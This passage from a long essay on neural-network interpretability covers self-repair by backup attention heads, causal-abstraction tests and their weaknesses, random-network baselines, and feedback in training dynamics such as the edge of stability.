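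Mueller found something like this in Pythia 70M, a very small model. Marks and colleagues had traced the *circuit* (the set of parts that jointly produce a behaviour) that this model uses to continue a numbered list. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing in it explained how that feature arose. Mueller repeated the analysis, this time treating the feature as the effect to explain, and found that features for particular numbers led to features for lists of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences. As with causal partitions, the causes found depend on which effect is being explained.

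### Finding the backups

Mueller recommends ablating components in combination, and also activating components that are normally inactive to test whether they can produce the behaviour. Testing combinations quickly takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small, one of the smallest language models in common use, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a method that needs less computation when the researcher already knows the main components. They used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John, for which Wang and colleagues had already identified three main heads and eight backups. Ablating the three main heads reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

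Gong and colleagues ablate every other head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method they tried that uses only the intact model. When they instead remove other groups of three heads whose removal does similar damage, the ranking is right only 40 per cent of the time. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing rather than being a general reaction to damage.

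They also checked that the heads they had found do the repairing. After ablating the three main heads, they held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not respond. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight randomly chosen heads instead.

The straight lines of Ahmad and colleagues fit some of this behaviour. They report that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small follow such a line, all with negative slopes. But the eight backups together already contributed a little (0.57) to the right answer before anyone removed anything, and they contributed more afterwards, so it would be misleading to describe every such head as one that works against the right answer and then does so less.

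The method works less well on other models. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the heads it selected made a circuit more complete than random heads did. But in three of the eight, adding the next heads of a type already known to matter would have worked at least as well. These results are evidence that backups can be found, but not yet that anyone can find all of them in a model whose circuits are unknown.

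### Does redundancy defeat localisation?

Some AI safety researchers draw a broader conclusion from self-repair. They argue that if a network can still give most of its answer after losing the layer that normally supplies it, the behaviour doesn't belong to any particular layer. They compare this to multiple realisability in the philosophy of mind. They stress that self-repair appeared without dropout during training, which suggests to them that networks naturally develop several ways of computing the same thing. On this view, dividing a network into causal parts can explain or predict its behaviour only to a limited extent.

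The argument moves too quickly from what happens after an ablation to what happened before it. If a city closes a bridge and traffic moves to another, we still know which bridge the cars crossed the day before. In GPT-2 small, three heads contributed most to producing the name in the intact model, and other heads contributed more once those three were removed. Both statements can be true, and a complete account of the mechanism would include both and map the redundancy. The amount of self-repair is also a poor measure of how many alternative routes exist, since part of it comes from normalisation and part from components that oppose the name less strongly after the ablation.

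The argument is more convincing as a warning about control. Someone who removes a component to prevent a behaviour can't assume the behaviour will stop, and a large model has too many combinations of components to test them all. Finding a cause also may not show where to intervene. Mueller cites Hase and colleagues, who found that the parts of a model that causal tests identified were not the best places to edit its weights.

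Multiple realisability can even be a reason to localise a cause at a higher level. If several sets of heads would have produced "Mary", the most informative explanation may be that the network represented Mary as the person receiving the drink, whichever heads produced the answer. This is Wimsatt's point about dynamical autonomy. But this explanation requires evidence that the network has such a macro-variable, and a correct answer is not enough to show that.

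Most findings so far are cases of ordinary redundancy or opposition. A backup head's effect depends on the state of the main heads, but a researcher can describe that dependence within a single perspective because all of them are heads. Normalisation connects every part of the network to every other, but through one simple formula. Neither backup heads nor normalisation makes the boundaries between parts unclear.

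Other findings look more like a causal thicket. The effect of a feature in one layer may depend on how much of it the next layer removes, so studying features also requires studying layers. The neurons that compensate for a removed head vary from one text to the next, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 per cent of the neurons in the final layer make small adjustments that largely cancel out. Wimsatt's definition requires unclear boundaries, not feedback, so a network could be a thicket even though its forward pass has no loops.

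Even these cases contain some order. The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found are strongest between neighbouring layers, which makes them easier to study than influences between arbitrary parts. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a single ablation can disturb some texts far more than others. If so, some of the disorder that Rushing and Nanda saw may come from the test rather than the network.

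## 2021 to 2026: matching a network to a higher-level explanation

When GPT-2 small continues a sentence with "Mary", it may have represented Mary as the person receiving the drink, or it may have used a cruder rule that usually gives the same name. Ablations show which heads matter but not which description is right. To find out, researchers write the proposed explanation as a small causal model and check whether changes inside the network have the effects that the small model predicts.

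*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory behind this method. An algorithm with a few understandable variables is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the algorithm match corresponding interventions on the network.

### Swapping one value

Suppose a network always adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, correctly. One hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Another is that it first computes *S*′ = *b* + *c* and then adds *a*. Both give the right total for every input, so nobody can choose between them from the answers alone.

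An *interchange intervention* can provide evidence for a hypothesis about which part of a network holds a variable. The researcher takes that part's activations from a run on a *source* input and puts them into a run on a *base* input. This is activation patching with a stricter standard of success, because the hypothesis has to predict the exact answer and not just a change.

Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7). Without a swap, the answer is 6. If the chosen part holds *S*, the swap brings in 4 + 5 = 9 while *c* remains 3, so the answer should be 12. If the part holds *S*′, the swap brings in 5 + 7 = 12 while *a* remains 1, so the answer should be 13.

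One swap may give the predicted answer by luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

An answer of 12 supports the first hypothesis, but it doesn't refute the second, whose variable might be elsewhere. Whether both can pass depends on the network. Suppose one unit in the middle layer holds *a* + *b* and another holds *c*. Swapping the first unit gives 12. The second hypothesis fails in this layer because no part of it holds *b* + *c*. The value of *b* can't be recovered from *a* + *b*, since a total of 3 might have come from 1 and 2 or from 2 and 1.

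Suppose instead that the middle layer has three units holding *a*, *b* and *c* separately, and the output unit adds all three in one step. Swapping the first two units gives 12, and swapping the last two gives 13. Both hypotheses pass every test of this kind, although the network never computes either partial sum. Both also pass when the swaps are made at the input of any correct adder, so we can't tell from a match there how the network adds.

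### From many activations to one variable

A test on a real network needs a rule for translating activations into the variables of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call this rule an *alignment*. It assigns a separate group of network variables to each variable of the algorithm and maps the group's activations to that variable's values. The explanation leaves out any network variables that aren't in a group. Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

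Their example is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. It has three middle units and one output:

$$y_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \max(0,\,x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)$$

With inputs 3 and 1, the units are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3. Geiger and colleagues first drop *y*<sub>3</sub>, so that the output depends directly on the inputs, and then merge *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> into one variable. Finally they reduce that variable to yes or no, according to whether the first number is larger. If yes, the output is the first number, and otherwise it is the second. Most people would explain the network this way.

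They present the result as an abstraction of the network, but the last step fails an interchange intervention. With 3 and 1 as the base and 10 and 1 as the source, the first number is larger in both, so swapping the yes-or-no variable should leave the answer at 3. In the network, however, the swap changes *y*<sub>1</sub> from 2 to 9, and the output becomes ½(9 + 0 + 4) = 6.5. "Yes" covers states with different effects, as a total cholesterol level does. The explanation gives the right output for every ordinary input but is wrong about what the parts do.

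Merging values works when the merged values have the same effect. Geiger and colleagues borrow a case from Yablo in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "Red" is the better value to cite because the shade of red does not affect whether the bird pecks.

Often no group of units holds one variable alone. Suppose that in another adder one unit has the activation *p* = *S* + *c* and a second has *q* = *S* − *c*. Half their sum is *S*, and half their difference is *c*. For the base input, *p* is 6 and *q* is 0, so *c* is 3. For the source input, *p* is 16 and *q* is 2, so *S* is 9. To swap in this *S* while keeping the base value of *c*, the researcher sets *p* to 9 + 3 = 12 and *q* to 9 − 3 = 6. If the output copies *p*, the answer is 12, as the first hypothesis predicts.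 Geiger and colleagues call such a swap a *distributed* interchange intervention. It depends on a map that turns the activations into new coordinates and back, and much of the later dispute concerns what kinds of map to allow.

Merging can also add loops that the network's forward pass doesn't have. If a unit in layer 1 affects a unit in layer 2, which affects a unit in layer 3, then merging the first and third units produces a variable that both affects the second unit and depends on it. Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction generally creates such loops. Unrolling them requires indexing the variables by time.

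### One small network, 45,543 explanations

If a network follows one algorithm in one place, a good test should find that algorithm there and nothing else. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try almost every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

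XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and accept either case. The question is which steps the network uses and which units carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In the first, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. To interpret these circuits, they labelled the units of each with logical operations that fitted the activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In the second strategy, they started from two algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched them under interchange interventions. They found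 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

The same activations can fit more than one label. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.2 as "on" will say the unit computes OR, while one who sets the threshold at 1 will say it computes AND. Each label leads to a different interpretation of the units that follow.

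As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. If anything, these counts are too low, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

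Some of these explanations differ only trivially. Méloux and colleagues count two as incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or put the same algorithm in different places. By this standard, two circuits that differ by one dispensable unit are incompatible, though most readers would call them the same explanation. The cases where two different algorithms both match the network perfectly are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these cases don't show that large language models have the same problem, but anyone who assumes that it goes away with size now has to justify that assumption.

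### When the map does the work

Another source of false matches is the map between activations and variables. Suppose an adder has a layer that stores its three inputs as the digits of one number, 123 for the base and 457 for the source, and later layers add up the digits. This layer contains no partial sums, but a flexible enough map can make it seem to hold one. The map computes the sum of the source's first two digits, 9, and replaces 123 with a number whose first two digits also add up to 9 and whose last digit is still 3, such as 453. The network then outputs 12, exactly as if the layer had held *S*. A similar map for *S*′ can replace 123 with 157, and the network outputs 13. Both matches are false because the map does the addition that the researcher credits to the network.

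Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. With no limit on the map, *any* algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network that solves it, at least for swaps between real inputs. The proof has these conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or endless, as all texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
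- Every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition lets a map recover the whole input and redo the calculation. The adder with *a* + *b* in one unit and *c* in another doesn't meet this condition, so no map could find *b* + *c* there. Sutter and colleagues show that language models of the usual design almost certainly meet it before training, if one ignores the rounding of numbers.

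A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They used a network with three hidden layers and tested algorithms that first decide whether a pair matches. With *linear* maps, which can only form weighted sums of activations, these algorithms fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which suggests that the variables are in the earlier layers. With more flexible maps, the fit was almost perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the variables are. In the best runs, flexible maps reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

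They also used the Mary and John task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Flexible maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy, although those models can't do the task. The largest model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly both before and after that.

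One algorithm for the task with pairs begins by copying the first object. Under the theorem, a perfect map should exist for this algorithm, but in practice it never scored much above 50 per cent with any map, about the same as guessing. Further tests suggested that the trained map was too small to represent the perfect one.

### Restricting the map and changing the names

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes something about how networks store information, and the results depend on that assumption. On the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as it should in a test of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues could not conclude from this that linear maps are the right ones. Other researchers have found features that networks seem to store in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. In some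 cases the linear map also scored higher than the model itself, so the map may have learned part of the task.

Testing on new inputs requires a weaker assumption. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a flexible map could not match the algorithm to the untrained model. The trained model still matched perfectly with a flexible map and fairly well with a linear one. This is a good test because the proposed rule concerns the order of the names, so it should work for any names. A map that has memorised how to handle "Juana" and "Kristi" fails on other names.

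This result comes from one model and one task, and people have to choose which changes the explanation should hold under. For the adder, one could fit the map on numbers below 50 and test it on larger ones. The map should still work if it found *S*, but fail if it learned a table of answers.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. The analysis compared many small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some were bound to show a pattern by chance.

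*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. A "dead salmon" is an explanation that a method produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In one of the paper's many examples, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find readable features in language models with random weights. In another, pictures meant to show which pixels a network relies on can look just as plausible after someone scrambles the network's weights.

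The remedy it proposes is to run the whole analysis again on many random versions of the network. If *B* random networks include *k* that score at least as well as the trained one, the estimated probability of such a result without training is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 20 do as well, *p* is 21/101, or about 0.21, and the finding is unimpressive.

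The paper reports three such comparisons. They all use *probes*, simple models that try to read some piece of information from the activations:

| What the probe looks for | Model | Compared with random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer clearly better |
| The grammatical role of each word | BERT | Only the middle layers clearly better |
| The location of a named place | Pythia 160M | Final layers clearly better, by a small margin |

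In the first comparison, every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, so a researcher who used only guessing as a baseline would have reported sentiment in all of them. The comparison with random networks doesn't mean that the trained model lacks this information. A word such as "awful" is strong evidence of a review's sentiment, and even random layers preserve some of that evidence. A probe can also predict much of a place's location from the initial code for its name, before any layer has processed it. The random networks help to separate what the model works out from what was already in its input.

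These three results don't directly test causal explanations, because a probe doesn't intervene on anything. But the same method can be used for causal explanations. Anyone who reports that a network matches an algorithm can also report how well the same kind of map matches that algorithm to random networks. Sutter's results show why readers should ask for this comparison.

### When another experiment helps

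A comparison with random networks is also a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. The comparison can show that training made a difference, but not which of two explanations of the trained network is right.

The paper's example has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two units, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is. A circuit with only *A*, only *B*, or both units gives the right answer for each input. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally simple and each leaves out half of the network.

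A stronger test is to set *A* to 1 when *X* is 0. The output is then 1, but the explanation that uses only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 refutes the explanation that uses only *A* in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains consistent with the results. This case has a single correct explanation, which the first test was too weak to identify.

Similarly, in the adder with three separate units, swapping only the unit for *a* gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. A model with *S* as the only variable in that layer makes no prediction about this swap, nor does a model with only *S*′. A model with *a*, *b* and *c* as three variables predicts 9, as well as the earlier answers of 12 and 13, so the two original hypotheses were partial descriptions of one arrangement.

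Asking more questions can rule out explanations that do not fit exactly, but it cannot restore any already ruled out. In a large network, the difficulty is knowing which questions to ask.

### Marr's levels and the aims of an explanation

Many researchers describe these choices using three levels that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982 for studying systems that process information. The *computational* level concerns what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level concerns what steps it takes and how it represents information. The *implementation* level concerns what physical parts carry out those steps. For the adder, the three descriptions might be that it finds a total, that it adds *a* and *b* first, and that certain units and weights do this.

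Geiger and colleagues place the algorithms they want to find at Marr's algorithmic level. In 2024, Zhonghao He and colleagues used Marr's three levels to organise methods for studying brains and artificial networks, and argued that understanding either requires all three levels.

Marr's levels are closer to List's descriptive levels, where one description fixes another, than to levels such as cells and organs. An algorithm doesn't consist of weights the way an organ consists of cells, and no level is larger than another. It has long been known that different machines can run the same algorithm. The results of Méloux and Sutter raise the opposite problem, that one machine can fit several algorithms. If that were always true, "the algorithmic level" would not refer to a single description of the network.

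Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm, which research should discover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead proposes a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions. Once someone has specified the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error, which explanation does best is an objective matter. Two explanations may still tie, in which case researchers should report the tie. Realists can accept this too, since discovering the true algorithm requires evidence that favours it over the others.

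Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argued in two 2025 papers that researchers should also judge explanations by the virtues that philosophers value in scientific theories, such as simplicity. That is sensible where one explanation is plainly simpler, but it gives no reason to prefer *A* or *B* in the example with two copies. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks either. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more unit than its rival.

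In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Iwan Williams and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers need philosophers as continuing partners, to help clarify what they mean by terms such as "explanation". The arguments over uniqueness support this view, since much of the disagreement about whether 159 matches are a problem comes from people wanting different things from an explanation.

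In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell hold that an emergent property is one we can describe by replacing a mechanism that has very many dimensions with a theory that has few variables. This suggests a reason to distrust very flexible maps, though they don't give it themselves. An algorithm with one yes-or-no variable seems to simplify a language model greatly, but if it fits only when a second large network translates the activations, most of the complexity has moved into the translation.

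Méloux and colleagues mention another approach, in which an explanation must pass many different tests at several levels. This resembles Wimsatt's robustness and, like it, requires the tests to be independent. Two tests are not independent if both score a circuit higher for producing the right output.

### Does a choice of explanations show a thicket?

Several explanations can fit one network for different reasons. The matches with untrained models come from weak tests. A model that can't do the task has no organisation for doing it, so the match shows only what the map can do. The network with two copies has ordinary redundancy, and a better experiment finds the one account that covers both. In both cases, it is clear where one part ends and another begins.

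The adder with three separate units is more like the four-room building whose walls all let through the same amount of heat. There is no best way to pair the units, so there is no particular pair that the network adds first.

People adopt different perspectives, in Wimsatt's sense, to explain different things. Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the behaviour and the style of explanation fixed, so their thousands of explanations are not evidence of perspectives. Finding perspectives in a network would require comparing good explanations of *different* behaviours to see whether they divide the same units in different ways.

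Suppose two units in a network have activations *u* and *v*, and the network's two outputs are *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. The sum best explains the first output, and the difference best explains the second. Each explanation uses both units, so neither variable corresponds to a single unit. But a researcher can swap in a different value of the sum while holding the difference fixed, and the second output won't change. In Wimsatt's terms, this network has descriptive complexity but not interactional complexity.

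If the second output is instead the difference *multiplied* by the sum, raising the difference by 1 raises this output by 6 when the sum is 6, but only by 2 when the sum is 2. The network is now interactionally complex too. Researchers could detect this with interchange interventions, by taking well-tested explanations of two behaviours, swapping a variable from the first, and checking whether the second still predicts correctly.

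One such dependence isn't enough to make a system a thicket, in which almost every explanation would need additions from elsewhere. Researchers can't tell whether a network is a thicket by counting the explanations of one behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues did, or by comparing a trained network with random ones.

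## 2021 to 2026: feedback during training and text generation

A single forward pass contains no loops, but loops appear when a network runs repeatedly. During training, the weights determine the loss, and the gradient of the loss determines how the weights change next. When a language model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one. In both cases, something that depends on the whole system helps determine the state of its parts a moment later.

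### The loop in training

Most training programs use some version of *gradient descent*. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. At every step, the program multiplies these rates by a small constant, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the results from the weights.

Suppose a network has only two weights, *u* and *v*, and its output is *uv*. If the desired output is 1, the loss is (*uv* − 1)². The gradient's entries are 2*v*(*uv* − 1) for *u* and 2*u*(*uv* − 1) for *v*. When *u* is 2 and *v* is 1, the loss is 1 and the entries are 2 and 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are 1.8 and 0.6. The output is now 1.08, and the entries have shrunk to about 0.1 and 0.3.

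Each weight's change depends on the other weight. If *v* had started at 3, the entry for *u* would have been 30 instead of 2, even with the same *u*. In a large network, each entry can depend on billions of weights.

### Does feedback blur the order of causes?

Stein and Raidl treat this loop as one of three reasons why learning in neural networks is hard to understand. They distinguish *prediction opacity*, where nobody knows why a trained network gives a certain answer, from *learning opacity*, where nobody understands how its weights changed during training. Researchers may face learning opacity even when they can inspect every step of training.

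Stein and Raidl define feedback as mutual dependence between different parts of a system. Other writers have placed this dependence between past and present interactions, between elements and their interactions, or between micro-level and system-wide properties. Stein and Raidl find dependence between micro-level and system-wide properties in training, where weight updates affect the gradient and the gradient constrains further updates. They compare this to the feedback between predators and prey.

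In their view, feedback tends to make the causal order unclear, because no simple one-way chain leads from one part of the loop to another. Following the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, they add that feedback challenges the idea that causes run only from lower levels to higher ones.

Dating the variables by training step restores most of the order here, as dates did for the rabbits. The weights at step 0 determine the gradient at step 0, which determines the weights at step 1. The gradient also passes Woodward's original, strict test, which the headache failed, because the program calculates the gradient separately from the weights. A researcher can therefore halve the gradient without changing the current weights. In the example, the new weights would be 1.9 and 0.8 instead of 1.8 and 0.6.

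The gradient also probably doesn't belong to a higher level than the weights. Each of its entries depends on the whole network, but it has as many entries as there are weights, so it is not a coarser description. The loss is a better candidate because it is a single number, but gradient descent uses only its slope, not its value. Adding 5 to the loss for every possible set of weights would not change the training.

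### What feedback does to explanation

Stein and Raidl's main argument is that feedback makes a system harder to explain. Scientists usually find a formula for how a system changes by solving its equations under fixed conditions. With feedback, the conditions change along with the system, so there is often no useful formula for its detailed states. Natural scientists then turn to computer simulations, which are themselves hard to follow.

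Researchers who study training, by contrast, have the exact rules and can run them. But they lack a useful theory of the details, so they have to generalise from experiments. Stein and Raidl list four weaknesses that Herrmann and colleagues found in such work: the experiments often favour the result the researchers want, they measure little besides performance, they rely on vague concepts, and their statistical tests make assumptions that rarely hold.

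The other two reasons concern sensitivity. In some systems a small difference at the start soon becomes large. For example, the rule that replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) turns 0.51 into about 0.53 after ten steps, but 0.52 into about 0.996. Networks are sensitive to how researchers choose the initial weights, and Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which this choice changed the error on new data by up to 12 per cent. Networks are also sensitive to their training data. In another experiment, an invisible change to one training image reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images, which even an expert could not have foreseen by looking at the altered image.

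Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of the learning process, not from lack of access or human limitations. Removing the three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be impossible to remove. Their argument does not use the idea of causal thickets, and they cite Wimsatt only on improving a model in stages and Humphreys only on simulations.

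Feedback is less to blame than the argument implies. The temperatures in the four-room building also depend on one another, yet three simple formulas describe them exactly. These formulas exist because heat flow is proportional to temperature difference. When quantities are multiplied together, as *u* and *v* are, there is often no such formula. The four weaknesses also seem to come partly from research practice, which people could improve without changing how networks learn.

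Stein and Raidl note that the populations in the predator-prey model have a simple description even though the individual animals do not, and they suggest looking for the right degree of coarse-graining in machine learning. Researchers have found a suitable degree in a well-measured case.

### Sharpness and its threshold

One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape and the weights as a position in it. The *curvature* in some direction is how quickly the slope changes as one moves that way, so a narrow valley has a high curvature across it. *Sharpness* is the curvature in the direction where it is largest. (In mathematical terms, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.)

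Suppose that the weights are at a distance *x* from the bottom of a valley, in the sharpest direction, and that the loss there is ½*Sx*², where *S* is the sharpness. The slope is then *Sx*. With a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1 - \eta S)\,x_t.$$

The distance shrinks only if the multiplier 1 − η*S* lies between −1 and 1, which requires *S* to be less than 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. If the sharpness is 150, the multiplier is −0.5, and each step overshoots the bottom but ends half as far away on the other side. If the sharpness is 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and each step ends 10 per cent further away, so after 50 steps the distance is about 117 times what it was.

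In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of network with plain gradient descent, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness tended to rise to the threshold, 2/η, and then stay at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run, even though one would expect training to work only while the sharpness stays below the threshold. They called this regime the *edge of stability*.

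In one network, trained with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200 and the weights began to swing along the sharpest direction. The swings grew for about 215 steps, until the loss jumped. The loss soon resumed its uneven fall, even though training should have failed.

A smaller learning rate avoids the edge, but training then takes many more steps. In a standard image-recognition network trained in very small steps, the sharpness rose from about 6 to more than 2,200. Staying below the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

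### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why the swings do not keep growing. The calculation above treats the curvature as constant, but a real valley is narrower in some places than in others. High on the side of a valley, the ground slopes down towards the bottom and also, more gently, towards where the valley is wider. Gradient descent follows both slopes, so the weights move towards lower sharpness as they swing.

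The second effect has size ½*x*² times the gradient of the sharpness. Because *x* is squared, the effect is the same on both sides of the valley, so it adds up while the swings cancel out. It is tiny when *x* is small and grows quickly as *x* increases.

Let *y* be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the simplest version of their theory, the size of the swings and the excess sharpness obey

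$$|x_{t+1}| = (1 + \eta y_t)\,|x_t|, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta x_t^2\right).$$

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β how strongly the swings lower it. For round numbers, take η = 0.01, α = 400 and β = 800. The sharpness then rises by 4 at each step and falls by 4*x*², so the two effects balance when *x* is 1 or −1. If the sharpness starts at 210, the equations give the following values:

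| Step | Sharpness | Multiplier | Size of swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | −1.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 218 | −1.18 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 221 | −1.21 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 219 | −1.19 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 205 | −1.05 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 193 | −0.93 | 2.14 |
| 12 | 167 | −0.67 | 1.55 |
| 14 | 161 | −0.61 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 174 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| 24 | 198 | −0.98 | 0.04 |

The swings grow while the sharpness is above 200. Once they exceed 1, they reduce the sharpness. When it falls below 200, the swings shrink, and then the sharpness can rise again.

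Damian and colleagues note that a change of variables turns this cycle into the Lotka-Volterra model. The swings behave like the wolves and the excess sharpness like the rabbits, though the sharpness rises at a steady rate instead of multiplying. In their trained networks, the cycles died down after a few rounds and the sharpness settled near the threshold.

This is feedback in Stein and Raidl's sense, but the order of causes is clear, because the sharpness and the swings at one step determine both at the next. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that shows the same behaviour and rigorously explains why training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η.

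Part of the loop has still not been fully explained. Damian and colleagues assume that ordinary training raises the sharpness but do not explain why. Their analysis also covers only the case where a single direction has reached the threshold, and their experiments looked much more chaotic when several had.

### Predicting the average path

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) dealt with several directions at once by describing only the average path of the weights, in which the swings cancel out.

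In the table, the sharpness is back at its starting value of 210 after 27 steps. The rises of 4 and the falls of 4*x*² must have cancelled over that time, so the average of *x*² must have been 1. We can work this out without following the individual swings, as long as we know that the sharpness doesn't keep rising or falling.

Let *L* be the loss and σ² the average of *x*². The smooth path, which they call a *central flow*, obeys

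$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right],$$

where *w* stands for all the weights, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss and ∇*S* is the gradient of the sharpness. The first term lowers the loss and the second lowers the sharpness. Below the threshold σ² is zero. At the threshold it takes the one value that stops the sharpness from rising any further, which is 2α/β in the simplified theory and therefore 1 in the example.

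When several directions reach the threshold, their swings affect one another and often become chaotic. Calculating the central flow then requires the average size of the swings in each direction and how they vary together across directions, both of which can be found by the same kind of reasoning. In one image-recognition network, a first direction reached the threshold around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600, and the predicted path stayed close to the real weights throughout.

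The central flow also explains why the loss can fluctuate and still fall in the long run. The weights bounce between the sides of the valley, while the central flow follows their average path near the bottom, where the loss is lower. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along the central flow, but they derived the flow by informal reasoning and tested it by experiment.

Their method becomes less accurate at large learning rates, and large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. It applies only when the program uses all the training data at every step. Most programs use a small random sample instead, and the sharpness then does not settle at a value that anyone can calculate in advance. Theorists are still working on the subject, as in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

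Even so, this result answers part of Stein and Raidl's worry. The fine details of training may be as hard to predict as they say, but those details affect the long-run path almost entirely through a few averages, which a theorist can derive from the rules despite the feedback.

### When the average is not enough

The biologist Thomas Schmickl (2022) draws the opposite lesson in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*. He argues that when a large-scale property feeds back on the parts, it may be impossible to predict that property from the rules for the parts. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are.

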